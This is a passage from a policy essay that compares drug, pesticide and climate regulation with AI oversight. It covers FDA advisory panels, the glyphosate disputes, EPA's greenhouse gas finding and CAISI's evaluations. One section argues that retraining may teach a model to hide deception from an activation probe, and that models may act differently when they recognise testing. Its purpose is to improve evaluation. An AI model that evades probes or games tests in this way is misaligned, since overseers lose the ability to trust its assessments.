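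The fall in the number of meetings is clearer. No drug committee met between July 2025 and April 2026, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of FDA's drug centre, said he would prefer to stop convening committees on individual drugs, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA moves to cut expert panel input on new drugs*. He called them "redundant" and a burden on the agency and companies. In KFF Health News's *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*, Robert Califf, a former commissioner who had sometimes disagreed with the committees, said he had "always thought it was an amazing system".

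FDA still uses the committees. According to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, one panel in 2026 voted 9 to 3 against a cell therapy for muscular dystrophy and, the next day, 10 to 3 for a skin cancer drug that FDA had twice rejected. In a notice, FDA renewed the charter of its cancer drug committee until September 2028.

FDA has also begun to use less formal "expert panels". Its commissioner cited one when the agency asked manufacturers to remove prominent warnings from menopause hormone treatments. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reports that two researchers, Daval and Kesselheim, question whether the panels are lawful. Kesselheim was one of the advisers who resigned over aducanumab. They point to a federal statute that requires an agency seeking advice from an outside group to announce the meeting, hold it in public and publish the documents.

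Counting how often FDA agrees with its advisory committees probably overstates their influence, since FDA might have reached the same decisions alone. FDA also chooses which drugs the committees review and which questions they answer. The aducanumab panel voted by a clear margin that the evidence did not show the drug helped patients, but FDA then based its decision on a question it had never asked the panel. The panel still made a difference by making Massie's criticisms public, so insurers, hospitals and Congress knew that FDA's own experts disagreed.

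### Amyloid and activations

Probes and features, the patterns researchers read from a model's activations, are surrogate endpoints too. Suppose a company finds that a deception probe gives high readings on its new model, retrains the model until the readings fall, and tells a regulator that the problem is solved. The fall in the readings is *Δ*, but the regulator needs to know whether the model now deceives people less, which the readings alone can't establish. The retraining may have taught the model to represent deception in a form the probe misses, much as most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested seemed to hide hacking knowledge instead of removing it.

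CAST showed that extra heartbeats predicted deaths well only until doctors began to treat the heartbeats. Similarly, a probe that detects deception accurately in ordinary models may not do so after retraining. To support a finding that retraining worked, researchers would need to lower the probe's readings in many deceptive models by the same method, then measure deception without using the probe. If the models whose readings fell most also deceived least, there would be some reason to trust the probe for that method. A company that switched to another method would have to test the link between readings and deception again.

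AI researchers can run the same model on the same prompt with and without a change to its activations, thousands of times in a day, and then restore the model exactly. Doctors have no equivalent, because they cannot observe the same patient both with and without amyloid. AI regulators therefore have less excuse for leaving a marker untested for years while a product is on sale.

In other respects, AI regulators are in a worse position than the FDA. CAST's investigators could count deaths, and PROLONG's could count early births. Many of the outcomes that worry AI regulators have never happened, or happen too rarely to measure, so researchers plant faults in models and look for those instead. A probe that finds planted deception may miss deception that arises in ordinary training. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, a problem that amyloid scans do not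 have. Findings may apply only to the model version studied, just as findings about Makena may not apply to natural progesterone, and developers replace their models every few months.

The institutions also differ. A new drug is illegal to sell until FDA approves it, so the company has to produce the evidence. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) concludes that FDA's methods suit particular uses of AI better than general-purpose models, because nobody can list in advance all the harm such a model might do. It adds that FDA's power drops sharply once a product is on sale. Most technical findings about frontier models concern products already in use, so AI regulators usually start in the position FDA was in with Makena in 2019, when the company could keep earning money from the product during the dispute.

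## Glyphosate: regulators who disagree and studies written by the maker

Glyphosate is the active ingredient in Roundup, a weedkiller that the American company Monsanto introduced in 1974. American farms used about 280 million pounds of it a year between 2012 and 2018, according to NIEHS, the US government's institute for environmental health research. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Eight months later the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reached a similar conclusion in 2017.

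Different authorities disagreed about glyphosate after reading many of the same studies, whereas the aducanumab dispute was among officials inside one agency. Monsanto had paid for a large share of the glyphosate studies, and its staff appear to have secretly helped write an influential review of them.

### Hazard, risk and the commercial product

A hazard is something that can cause harm at some dose, while a risk is the chance that it will cause harm at the doses people receive. On its public information page, *Glyphosate*, EPA uses this distinction to explain why it disagrees with IARC: IARC asks whether a chemical can cause cancer under any conditions, while EPA looks at real-world exposure.

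In a large rodent study published in 2025, cancers appeared mostly at a daily dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight (Health Nerd, 2026, *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer*). An adult weighing 75 kilograms would have to swallow nearly four grams of glyphosate a day to match that. Glyphosate could be a hazard at that dose and still pose no measurable risk to someone who eats traces of it in bread.

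But this doesn't explain why the authorities disagreed, because EFSA and EPA also doubted that glyphosate was a hazard. *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent*, a report on a scientific workshop, rejects this explanation and another popular one, that IARC looked at commercial weedkillers while the regulators looked at pure glyphosate.

The difference between glyphosate and Roundup still matters, because Roundup contains other ingredients, including surfactants, which increase its effect on plants. *Glyphosate & Glyphosate Formulations*, from the US government's National Toxicology Program, describes tests of glyphosate and 13 products that contain it. Glyphosate alone had only weak effects on cells, and only at concentrations far above typical exposure. Several products caused signs of a type of cell damage often linked to cancer, but the amount of damage did not depend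 on how much glyphosate they contained, so the other ingredients were probably responsible.

ATSDR, a US health agency, notes that animal tests of pure glyphosate are relevant to people who eat the residues but may have little relevance to people who spray glyphosate products. A finding that glyphosate is safe therefore doesn't establish that Roundup is safe for a farm worker.

### Unpublished company studies

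Pesticide makers have to give regulators animal studies before they can sell a product, and they usually keep the full reports confidential. IARC uses only publicly available evidence, so for many of the company studies on glyphosate it had to rely on summaries published by other bodies. *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity*, a defence of the EU assessment by scientists who worked on it, compares that assessment with IARC's.

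| | IARC | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Human studies | Published studies, with a plausible link to cancer: "limited evidence" | The same studies, with weak and contradictory results: less than "limited evidence" |
| Rodent studies | Summaries of company studies, by EPA and a United Nations panel | Full company reports, covering more mice and rats |
| Reading of the rodent results | Tumours rose with dose in one sex in some studies | Mostly negative, with inconsistent increases at very high doses |

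The EU assessors had the advantage of more data. A full report lets a reader check whether the high-dose animals were already ill from the chemical, which could make their tumours a poor guide to its effects at lower doses. However, outsiders could not check the EU's reading of reports they were not allowed to see, whereas anyone could check IARC's. An authority that relies on confidential company studies gets better evidence, but its conclusions are harder to verify.

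### Counting tumours in rodents

According to the workshop report, most of the disagreement came from how each side analysed the animal studies. Suppose a laboratory gives four groups of 50 mice no glyphosate, a low dose, a medium dose and a high dose, and finds 0, 1, 2 and 4 tumours. A pairwise comparison uses only the untreated and high-dose groups. If glyphosate had no effect, the chance of all four tumours in those two groups being in the dosed mice would be about 6 per cent. A trend test uses all four groups, and the chance of a rise this steep would be about 2 per cent. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, the result is statistically significant in the trend test but not in the pairwise comparison.

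EPA's own cancer guidelines state that significance in "either kind of test", trend or pairwise, "is sufficient" to rule out chance. Yet both EPA and EFSA dismissed positive trends partly on the grounds that the pairwise comparisons were not significant. Requiring significance in both tests makes it more likely that a real effect will be missed.

The regulators had a reasonable worry about false positives. If researchers check 20 kinds of tumour in each sex across 12 studies, they perform 480 tests, and up to about 24 could fall below the 5 per cent significance threshold by chance. One reanalysis of ten glyphosate studies allowed for this by repeatedly shuffling the animals among the dose groups. The shuffled data produced as many results below the threshold as the real data in 8 or 12 per cent of shuffles, depending on the version of the method. The reanalysis concluded that there was no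 strong evidence of cancer. Another reanalysis, which looked for consistency between studies, found strong evidence for several tumours, including lymphomas in mice.

An 8 or 12 per cent chance is too high to establish that glyphosate causes cancer in rodents, but too low to be very reassuring. Whether to require one positive test or two depends partly on whether a false alarm or a missed carcinogen would be worse. Wagner's formaldehyde example involved a similar policy choice about which tumours to count.

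### The panel of 2016 and the ruling of 2022

In December 2016 EPA took its draft conclusion to its scientific advisory panel on pesticides. The panel split over whether glyphosate was linked to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a group of cancers that start in white blood cells. Some members agreed with EPA that the human studies could not settle the question, while others saw limited but suggestive evidence of a link. Members also disagreed about the overall classification, with some supporting "not likely to be carcinogenic" and others preferring "suggestive evidence of carcinogenic potential". In its report, the panel criticised EPA for departing from its own guidelines, including on statistical tests.

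EPA kept its "not likely" finding when it published its assessment a year later. It wrote that even small increases in cancer "were contradicted by studies of equal or higher quality", as quoted in *EPA Findings*, a page by Bayer, the German company that bought Monsanto in 2018.

Opponents challenged EPA's 2020 interim decision, which was based on this assessment. In June 2022 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the part on human health. EPA had said it could not determine whether glyphosate was linked to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, yet concluded that glyphosate was not likely to cause cancer. The judges also found that EPA had discounted rodent tumours in ways its guidelines did not support.

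The court compared EPA's reasoning with EPA's own written rules, which judges can do without expertise in toxicology. It did not find that glyphosate causes cancer or that IARC was right. EPA's rules let the court catch a poorly reasoned finding even though judges usually defer to agencies on science. Nobody could have made the same comparison for the order against Fable 5, because the Commerce Department had published no rules for judging a jailbreak.

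The court also gave EPA until October 2022 to redo the ecological part of its decision. EPA could not meet the deadline and withdrew the whole decision that September, though glyphosate stayed on sale. According to the Genetic Literacy Project, EPA said its cancer finding was not necessarily wrong and promised to "revisit and better explain" it.

### EPA's unfinished review

By early December 2026, EPA still had not published a replacement. In August it released a list of studies it had found and said it would finish its new health assessment late in the year (EPA, 2026). In September it announced that it would work with the Department of Health and Human Services to gather more evidence. *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study* (Neeley, 2026) gives early 2027 as the expected date.

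The review is under political pressure from both sides. President Trump has signed an order to expand American production of glyphosate, while his health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has argued for years that it is dangerous. EPA's head, Lee Zeldin, has promised to leave the review to "dedicated career scientists", according to E&E News' *Lee Zeldin says he won’t influence EPA’s glyphosate review* (2026).

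Kennedy's department asked NIEHS in late 2025 to examine the cancer evidence. In November 2026 the institute released three papers, which had not yet been peer reviewed and contain no new experiments. Gillam (2026), in *New Research Bolsters Evidence That Glyphosate Herbicide Can Cause Cancer*, emphasises the papers' finding of a "positive association" between glyphosate products and cancers of the blood and lymph system. Health Nerd emphasises a later passage, where the scientists write that "chance cannot be reasonably ruled out", and concludes that they essentially agree with EPA.

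But the summary paper, which Health Nerd also quotes, concludes that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen", although the effects were generally small and did not appear in every study. This is weaker than IARC's "probably" but also hard to reconcile with EPA's "not likely".

NIEHS could have made the comparison easier by rating the strength of the evidence. Its *Protocol Development* shows that NIEHS scientists planned to do this, then dropped the step when they decided to write journal papers instead. Without a rating, both sides can quote the papers in their favour.

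### The review by Williams, Kroes and Munro

In 2000 the scientists Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a long review of glyphosate's safety in the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*. According to Nestle (2026), they found that glyphosate did no harm to people other than eye irritation. None of the three worked for Monsanto, so readers could reasonably take their conclusion as an independent check on the company.

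The evidence that the 2000 review wasn't independent came out through lawsuits by people with cancer. In February 2015, a month before IARC's decision, a Monsanto employee emailed colleagues about a proposed new review. California Insider's *Journal Retracts Paper Often Cited in Saying Roundup Ingredient Glyphosate Is Safe* quotes the email, in which the employee suggested that Monsanto could save money by writing some sections itself, and that the outside experts "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that this was how the company had "handled Williams Kroes & Munro, 2000".

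The email was written 15 years later and does not show who wrote which paragraph, but the employee was describing the arrangement to colleagues as a precedent and had no obvious reason to invent it.

The journal retracted the review in November 2025. According to GMWatch, a campaign group, the editor said that a paper by Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, had prompted a formal complaint that summer. The retraction notice gives several reasons besides the hidden authorship, including possible payments from Monsanto to the authors that the review did not disclose. U.S. Right to Know's *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems* quotes the editor as saying that the authors' conclusion was "based solely on unpublished studies from Monsanto". The authors had left out other long-term studies of toxicity and cancer that were available at the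 time.

A group of toxicologists argue in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) that the journal should reverse the retraction. Ghost-writing does not make the underlying studies wrong, and regulators can still examine them directly. But a review's value depends on how its authors chose and judged the evidence, and nobody can tell how much of that work Monsanto did for this one.

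EPA says the retraction does not affect its assessment. The agency listed the review in its 2017 literature search, but says it does not rely directly on review articles. It says it uses them to find relevant studies, which it then evaluates itself. This answer is fair but incomplete. If a review omits relevant studies, the agency may miss them too, and even a careful official may be influenced by reading that respected outsiders have already found the chemical safe.

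This route to expertise capture differs from the one in the aducanumab case, where FDA knew it was working with Biogen and could, in principle, allow for that. An official who doesn't know that a company helped write a paper can't allow for it, and may also count the same evidence twice, first as a company study and then as an independent review confirming it.

A similar case may have occurred in 2016, when another journal published a set of papers, advertised as an independent review, that rejected IARC's conclusion. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group that has campaigned against glyphosate, says at least one Monsanto employee extensively edited a manuscript, although the published disclosure stated that no company employee had reviewed it. The publisher acknowledged misconduct but did not retract the papers.

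### The evidence Monsanto did not write

Defenders of glyphosate point out that the case for its safety never depended on one review. Genetic Literacy Project's *Reviewing the evidence on the benefits and dangers of glyphosate* (2026) refers to more than 2,000 studies, and the EPA refers to more than 6,000. These totals overstate the evidence on cancer, because most of the studies are about something else. Health Nerd counts about a dozen relevant animal studies, and the NIEHS comparison for non-Hodgkin lymphoma covers six human studies.

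Their best evidence is the Agricultural Health Study, run by the National Cancer Institute and other US agencies. It has followed more than 50,000 licensed pesticide users in Iowa and North Carolina since the 1990s and found no overall link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma. Researchers asked participants about their pesticide use before most cancers appeared, so a diagnosis could not distort their memories. NIEHS rated the study high quality.

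The study could have missed a small effect, because people often misremember how much of a pesticide they used, which blurs the difference between heavy and light users. It also found a possible increase in a rare leukaemia among the heaviest users. But Monsanto did not write the study, and it gives good reason to think that any risk of lymphoma is small. EPA's conclusion could therefore turn out to be roughly right, even though the court found the agency's reasoning inadequate.

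### *Monsanto v. Durnell*

John Durnell, a Roundup user from St Louis with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, won damages under Missouri law because Monsanto had not warned him about cancer. On 25 June 2026, while EPA was still reviewing the science, the US Supreme Court reversed the judgment by seven votes to two, in a ruling on who can require a cancer warning.

Federal pesticide law blocks a state failure-to-warn claim if EPA has registered the product and approved its label without a cancer warning (Hjelmaas, 2026, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that federal law required Monsanto to use the approved label, so Missouri could not demand a different one. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, argued in dissent that Durnell's claim matched a federal ban on misbranded pesticides and so added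 nothing to federal law (Greenberg Traurig, *SCOTUS Holds FIFRA Expressly Preempts State Law Failure to Warn Claims*).

The ruling bars state juries from requiring a health warning that EPA has decided is unnecessary. It does not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer or prevent EPA from changing its position. People can still sue over defective design, fraud or negligence, although Martin (2026) reports in *Roundup Settlement Gains Court Approval* that Bayer recently won a trial on such claims.

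In November a Missouri judge approved a nationwide settlement of up to $7.25 billion for Roundup users who have non-Hodgkin lymphoma or develop it later. Bayer still denies that Roundup causes cancer. Lieb (2026) notes in *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer* that the Supreme Court's ruling had made it more likely that people who rejected the deal would get nothing. The payments are therefore very weak evidence about whether Roundup causes cancer.

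The ruling makes EPA's judgement more important at a time when the agency has no completed review to support it. The ruling may also make errors harder to discover. Monsanto's emails became public because people sued the company, and EPA had not uncovered them. If fewer people can sue, companies will have to hand over fewer internal documents.

### Reading a developer's own test report

An authority that relies on an AI developer's test report is in much the same position as EPA reading Monsanto's studies. The company knows its product best and can afford the tests, so refusing its evidence would be wasteful. The glyphosate case suggests what else the authority should ask for.

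The authority should know who designed, ran and paid for the tests, and who wrote or edited the report. This matters most for reports by outside testers. Readers expect a company to present its own model favourably, but they will trust an outside laboratory more and may not know that the developer chose the questions or rewrote the conclusions. The authority could ask for earlier drafts and the developer's comments on them.

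The authority also needs the raw data, which for an AI model means the full transcripts, prompts, scoring instructions and a record of every run, including those the company abandoned. Otherwise it will have to work from summaries, as IARC often did. The authority should publish its statistical rules before it sees the results, and explain any departure from them. The report should also specify whether the company tested the bare model or the product with its tools and filters, since the two can differ, as glyphosate and Roundup do.

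Independent testers can repeat AI evaluations much more easily than pesticide studies. A rodent cancer study takes about two years, but testers can repeat many AI evaluations in days if they have the same version of the model. Rerunning the company's test will catch mistakes and selective reporting, but the authority needs somebody else to design a new test to find out whether the company asked the right questions.

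A demand for raw data can also work against independent researchers. EPA now asks people who submit glyphosate studies to provide the underlying data or explain how to get them. University scientists may lack permission to share medical records, and outside AI researchers usually cannot obtain a developer's internal logs. An authority that ignored every study without complete data could end up relying mainly on the company's own studies. It would do better to accept incomplete outside evidence, give it less weight, and use its own powers to get the missing data from the developer.

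## The EPA's greenhouse gas endangerment finding, made in 2009 and rescinded in 2026

EPA has kept its view of glyphosate through several changes of president, even after a court rejected its reasoning, but it reversed itself on greenhouse gases. In 2009 it found that carbon dioxide and five other gases endanger public health and welfare. The law firm Davis Polk describes this "endangerment finding" as the legal foundation for most federal climate regulation since 2010. EPA withdrew the finding in February 2026 without deciding that the science behind it was wrong.

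### How EPA made the finding

Section 202(a) of the Clean Air Act requires the EPA Administrator to set standards for pollutants from new vehicles if the Administrator judges that they add to air pollution that can "reasonably be anticipated" to harm public health or welfare. In 2003 the EPA refused a petition to set such standards for greenhouse gases. It argued that the Act did not cover global climate change, and that regulating would be unwise in any case because the science was still developing.

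The Supreme Court rejected both arguments in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). *Eliminating the Foundation*, a legal analysis from Harvard (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026), recounts that the Court had "little trouble" fitting greenhouse gases into the Act's definition of an air pollutant. The Court also held that EPA had to make a "scientific judgment" about whether the gases contribute to climate change, without considering whether regulation was a good idea. The agency could refuse to regulate only if it found that they do not contribute, or if it had a reasonable explanation for not deciding.

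EPA answered in 2009 with two findings. The first was that the six gases together endanger people by warming the climate, which worsens heat, air quality and extreme weather and damages coasts and crops. The second was that American vehicles contribute to the problem, since they produced 4.3 per cent of the world's annual greenhouse gas emissions. EPA admitted that it would normally expect a larger share before regulating a source of local pollution, but it reasoned that every contributor to a global problem looks small and each must still do its part.

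EPA relied mainly on assessments by the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the US government's Global Change Research Program and the National Academies, which advise the government on science. It did not do the climate research itself. The three bodies convene large groups of scientists to review the published research, and other experts criticise the drafts. EPA therefore had a summary of the evidence that neither its own officials nor the regulated companies had written. By contrast, Monsanto's staff appear to have helped write the glyphosate review.

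Industry groups and some states complained that EPA had delegated its judgement to outsiders. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges to national air pollution rules, disagreed and upheld the finding. It held that the Clean Air Act requires EPA to decide only whether the pollution endangers people and whether vehicles contribute to it. The Supreme Court declined to review that part of the decision.

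The critics' objections to the procedure were stronger. EPA never sent the finding to its Science Advisory Board, and the D.C. Circuit excused this because nobody had shown that the board's advice would probably have changed the result. In 2010 and 2022, EPA also did not invite public comment before rejecting petitions to reopen the finding. The first Trump administration, which took office in 2017, nevertheless left the finding unchallenged when it rewrote the emission limits for power plants.

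### The Climate Working Group

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered the EPA to advise whether the finding was lawful and still applicable. That spring the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, recruited five outside scientists to write a report on climate science. The Environmental Defense Fund, which later sued over the group, describes them as hand-picked opponents of climate action. Francis Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, calls them "five of the top people in the field" in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026).

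The group worked in secret until EPA published its proposal to rescind the finding, in August 2025. In the proposal, EPA mainly argued that it lacked the legal authority to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles. As an alternative, it proposed a new scientific finding that the assumptions of 2009 were "unduly pessimistic", that EPA had neglected the benefits of warming, and that predictions of warming were very uncertain. EPA cited the group's report 22 times in the proposal.

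More than 85 climate scientists wrote a rebuttal arguing that the report misrepresented the research it cited. In September the National Academies sent EPA a review that affirmed the 2009 finding and concluded that the evidence for it had since become stronger. Like the working group's report, the review was meant to influence EPA's decision. But the Academies are a permanent institution that no party to the dispute had set up for the purpose, and the Clean Air Act requires EPA to consider their relevant findings when it proposes a rule.

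### What the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 to control how officials take advice from outside groups. An agency that sets up such a group must choose members with a fair balance of views, hold open meetings and make the group's records public. It must also guard against improper influence by the officials who appointed the members. Daval and Kesselheim invoked this statute against FDA's informal expert panels.

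The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued in August 2025. The government argued that the Act did not apply, because the five scientists had only reviewed literature and had not given advice. A federal judge in Massachusetts rejected this argument in September and ordered the release of the group's records in December. On 30 January 2026 the judge ruled that the Energy Department had broken the Act's rules on meetings, records, balance and influence.

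Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026) quotes some of the released emails. An Energy Department official told the group that its "exact charge" was to update the science relevant to the endangerment finding, and that EPA wanted the report to carry the Energy Department's name. According to another message, EPA would wait for the report and include it in its rule. EPA had therefore helped arrange the report, but a reader of the proposal would have thought EPA was citing another department's independent review.

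The Act's requirements would have made that harder. With open meetings, other scientists could have pointed out errors before EPA relied on the report. Balanced membership would have made agreement among the five more informative, because agreement among people chosen for similar views is weak evidence that they are right. Neither requirement would have stopped the government from commissioning a sceptical report, which can be useful because sceptics sometimes find mistakes that a large panel has missed.

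The judge did not rule on whether the report's science was correct, and did not forbid the EPA to use it. But Kranz and colleagues think the ruling and the scientists' criticism together probably persuaded the EPA that relying on the report would be legally risky.

### The final rule

EPA announced its decision on 12 February 2026 and published it six days later. *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) states in a footnote that the agency is not relying on the working group's report "for any aspect of this final action". EPA also dropped the alternative scientific finding. It wrote that the Administrator, Lee Zeldin, still had concerns about the 2009 science, but that EPA had no authority to resolve them under this part of the Act. It called the National Academies' review "not pertinent" because it based its decision on legal grounds.

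A member of the working group had anticipated this approach in one of the released emails, from April 2025. The member recommended an essay to the others as a good explanation of why the administration might prefer to act "without a science paper", and added that it would be more complex to argue that research since 2010 had invalidated the finding.

EPA gave three main reasons for the rescission:

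1. "Air pollution" in section 202(a) means pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. Greenhouse gases do their harm by mixing through the whole atmosphere, so the section does not cover them. EPA also decided that it could not judge the danger separately from the vehicles' own contribution, or issue a finding without setting standards at the same time.

2. The response to climate change is too important for an agency to decide without clear permission from Congress. The Supreme Court calls this principle the major questions doctrine.

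3. Regulating vehicles would be futile, because it would hardly affect the climate.

Critics reply that the Supreme Court dealt with most of this in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). EPA now says the decision interpreted only the Act's general definition of "air pollutant" and left open the meaning of "air pollution" in section 202(a). Kranz and colleagues point out that EPA had made nearly the same distinction in 2003, and that the Court expressly held that EPA could regulate these gases from new vehicles. The Act's definition of "welfare" also mentions climate, which EPA reads as local or regional weather.

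EPA bases its major questions argument on two later Supreme Court cases. In 2014 the Court stopped the agency from requiring greenhouse gas permits for many smaller sources, such as office buildings, and in 2022 it struck down a plan to move electricity generation away from coal. Neither case was about vehicles, and in 2014 the Court called adding greenhouse gases to the vehicle standards a "modest step".

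The critics have the better argument under existing precedent, but they could still lose. All five justices in the 2007 majority have left the Court, and the Court as a whole is now less willing to find broad powers in old statutes.

### How small is too small?

The third reason, futility, depends on a factual claim. EPA used climate models to estimate that if every vehicle in the United States stopped emitting greenhouse gases, the world would be 0.037°C cooler by 2100 than otherwise, and the sea 1.4 centimetres lower. EPA called these effects trivial, noting that measured global temperature had varied by 0.14°C between 2016 and 2025.

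The comparison with recent variation is misleading because a lasting change of 0.037°C would affect every later year, warm or cool, even if year-to-year variation made it hard to detect. By EPA's reasoning, almost any source could also be excused. The world's emissions could be divided into about 23 shares the size of the one EPA attributed to American vehicles in 2009, and each would look too small to matter. In 2007 the Supreme Court rejected the assumption that a small step cannot help because it is small.

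EPA has a reasonable point about costs. If a rule is very expensive and has little effect on the climate, a government may sensibly decide that the money would do more good elsewhere. But how much cooling would justify the expense is a policy choice that cannot be determined from the models. EPA combined that choice with a scientific estimate and presented the result as a legal conclusion, much as the agencies Wagner described presented their policy choices as science.

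### *FCC v. Fox* and the advantage of a legal reason

An agency that changes its policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for the new policy, but it usually need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. The Supreme Court held this in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). The Federal Communications Commission had long tolerated isolated swear words on television, then decided that even one could be indecent, and the Court upheld the change.

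The Court made an exception for when a new policy rests on factual findings that contradict the earlier ones. The agency must then give a more detailed justification, including why it is disregarding the facts it relied on before. The same applies when people have made serious commitments based on the old policy.

If EPA had adopted its alternative scientific finding, it would have had to explain why it no longer accepted the evidence of 2009. That would have meant answering the National Academies, with a report from an unlawfully run committee as its main support. EPA instead said that it had never had the power to regulate, so it did not have to contradict or defend its earlier findings about the climate. It added that the rule should not be read as a new endorsement of them.

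EPA treated the exception for people's commitments similarly. Carmakers had spent heavily to meet the standards, and industry had mostly not asked EPA to rescind the finding. EPA replied that such commitments cannot justify keeping a programme that Congress never authorised. It acknowledged that the Supreme Court had not settled whether an old policy's illegality is enough to explain a new one.

The exception may, however, apply to EPA's futility argument, which claims that ending all vehicle emissions would achieve nothing material. That is hard to reconcile with EPA's 2024 statement that "every ton abated has benefits for centuries", and a court could reasonably ask for a fuller explanation of what changed. But EPA could lose on futility and still win the case, because it wrote the rule so that any one of its reasons could support the rescission alone.

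A rescission based on law can also be harder to undo than one based on science. If the reason were scientific, a future EPA could review new evidence and make the endangerment finding again. Since 2024, though, courts have treated a statute as having one best meaning. If the Supreme Court accepts EPA's reading as that meaning, then no matter how strong the evidence became, a later administration could not regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles unless Congress changed the law.

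### The litigation so far

Health and environmental groups filed the first challenges in the D.C. Circuit on 18 February 2026, the day EPA published the rule. Another 24 states and a number of cities and counties followed in March, according to a timeline kept by Harvard's environmental and energy law programme. In April the states and the groups also asked EPA to reconsider, because the public had had no chance to comment on the new technical analysis in the final rule. *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* (Chemnick, 2026) reports a further legal challenge in June over the agency's procedures.

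The court has moved slowly. On 22 April it set deadlines for preliminary motions but declined to schedule the main written arguments, according to Menton's *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026). One of those motions asked the court to suspend the rescission, which had taken effect on 20 April. Watts Up With That? complained in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) that in mid-August the court had still not decided the preliminary motions or scheduled the main arguments.

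On 29 July most of the challengers asked the court to pause the case for 30 days so that EPA could redo its futility analysis. They said EPA had replaced an analysis based on the working group's report with one that used "previously undisclosed methodologies, data, assumptions, and inputs". EPA says it did the new modelling to evaluate the comments it received. The objection is strong because outside scientists were better able to check the futility analysis than any other part of the rule.

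Menton thinks the challengers' real aim is to delay the case, in the hope that a new president will restore the finding in 2029. Delay would help them, while a quick Supreme Court victory would help the present administration bind its successors. The case was still pending on 19 November (Jones 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*).

The EPA has also begun to apply the same reasoning to power plants. In September it repealed their 2024 carbon limits and proposed to remove all their remaining greenhouse gas standards, arguing that the Act does not authorise any. *EPA Power Repeal Draws New Court Challenges* (Jones, 2026) reports that states, cities and health groups have challenged the repeal.

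### New evidence or a new government

An authority may change a finding because new evidence has emerged or because a new government has taken office. The FDA withdrew its approval of Makena after a large trial failed to reproduce the original result. The EPA rescinded the endangerment finding after an election, although the evidence for it had grown stronger.

The EPA says openly that the "election of a new Administration is an independent and sufficient basis" for revising its legal interpretations. It cites Justice William Rehnquist's separate opinion in *State Farm*, the seatbelt case, where he defended an agency's right to reconsider a rule's costs and benefits when a new administration takes office. That principle is fair for costs and benefits, because voters are entitled to decide how much they will pay to limit climate change, but an election provides no evidence about whether greenhouse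 gases are dangerous.

The wording of section 202(a) makes it difficult to separate the scientific question from the policy question, because EPA must regulate a pollutant from vehicles once it finds that the pollutant endangers people. An administration that accepts the science but opposes the regulation cannot keep the finding and decline to regulate, so it has a strong motive to attack the finding. If Congress had let EPA publish its scientific conclusion and then decide separately whether to act, the conclusion might have survived the change of policy.

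Findings about AI models will often need to change for good technical reasons. Anthropic had a new safeguard against the Fable 5 jailbreak within three weeks, so an authority that reversed a finding that quickly might only be responding to new facts. To show this, it would have to explain what evidence had changed. The US government gave no such explanation when it lifted the Fable 5 order. An assessment independent of the government, from a body like the National Academies or the EU's scientific panel on AI, would also help.

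The Commerce Department could also have ended the Fable 5 order on a purely legal ground, as EPA did with the endangerment finding. It only needed to return to its earlier advice that using software over the internet is not an export. Both models would have come back into use without the government having to say whether the jailbreak was dangerous.

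## US government evaluations of Chinese open-weight models

The Commerce Department published no evidence when it restricted Fable 5, but its AI testing body, CAISI, has published detailed evaluations of Chinese models. These models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. CAISI can therefore test them without the developer's permission, and anyone who doubts a result can test the same model. Official testers in Britain and Japan have since checked some of CAISI's findings on hacking and reached similar results.

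### CAISI's place in government

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Lutnick as saying shortly before the change, "We're not going to regulate it."

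CAISI cannot make a company hand over a model, but American developers voluntarily let it test theirs. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, doubt that even the president could compel a company to disclose a model. They conclude that this is not clearly covered by any power in the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence.

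CAISI also has no statute of its own. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to write it into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until one passes, an administration can easily reorganise it. Chris Fall, who was running CAISI, resigned in July after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). By October CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. That month Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science and cybersecurity advisers.

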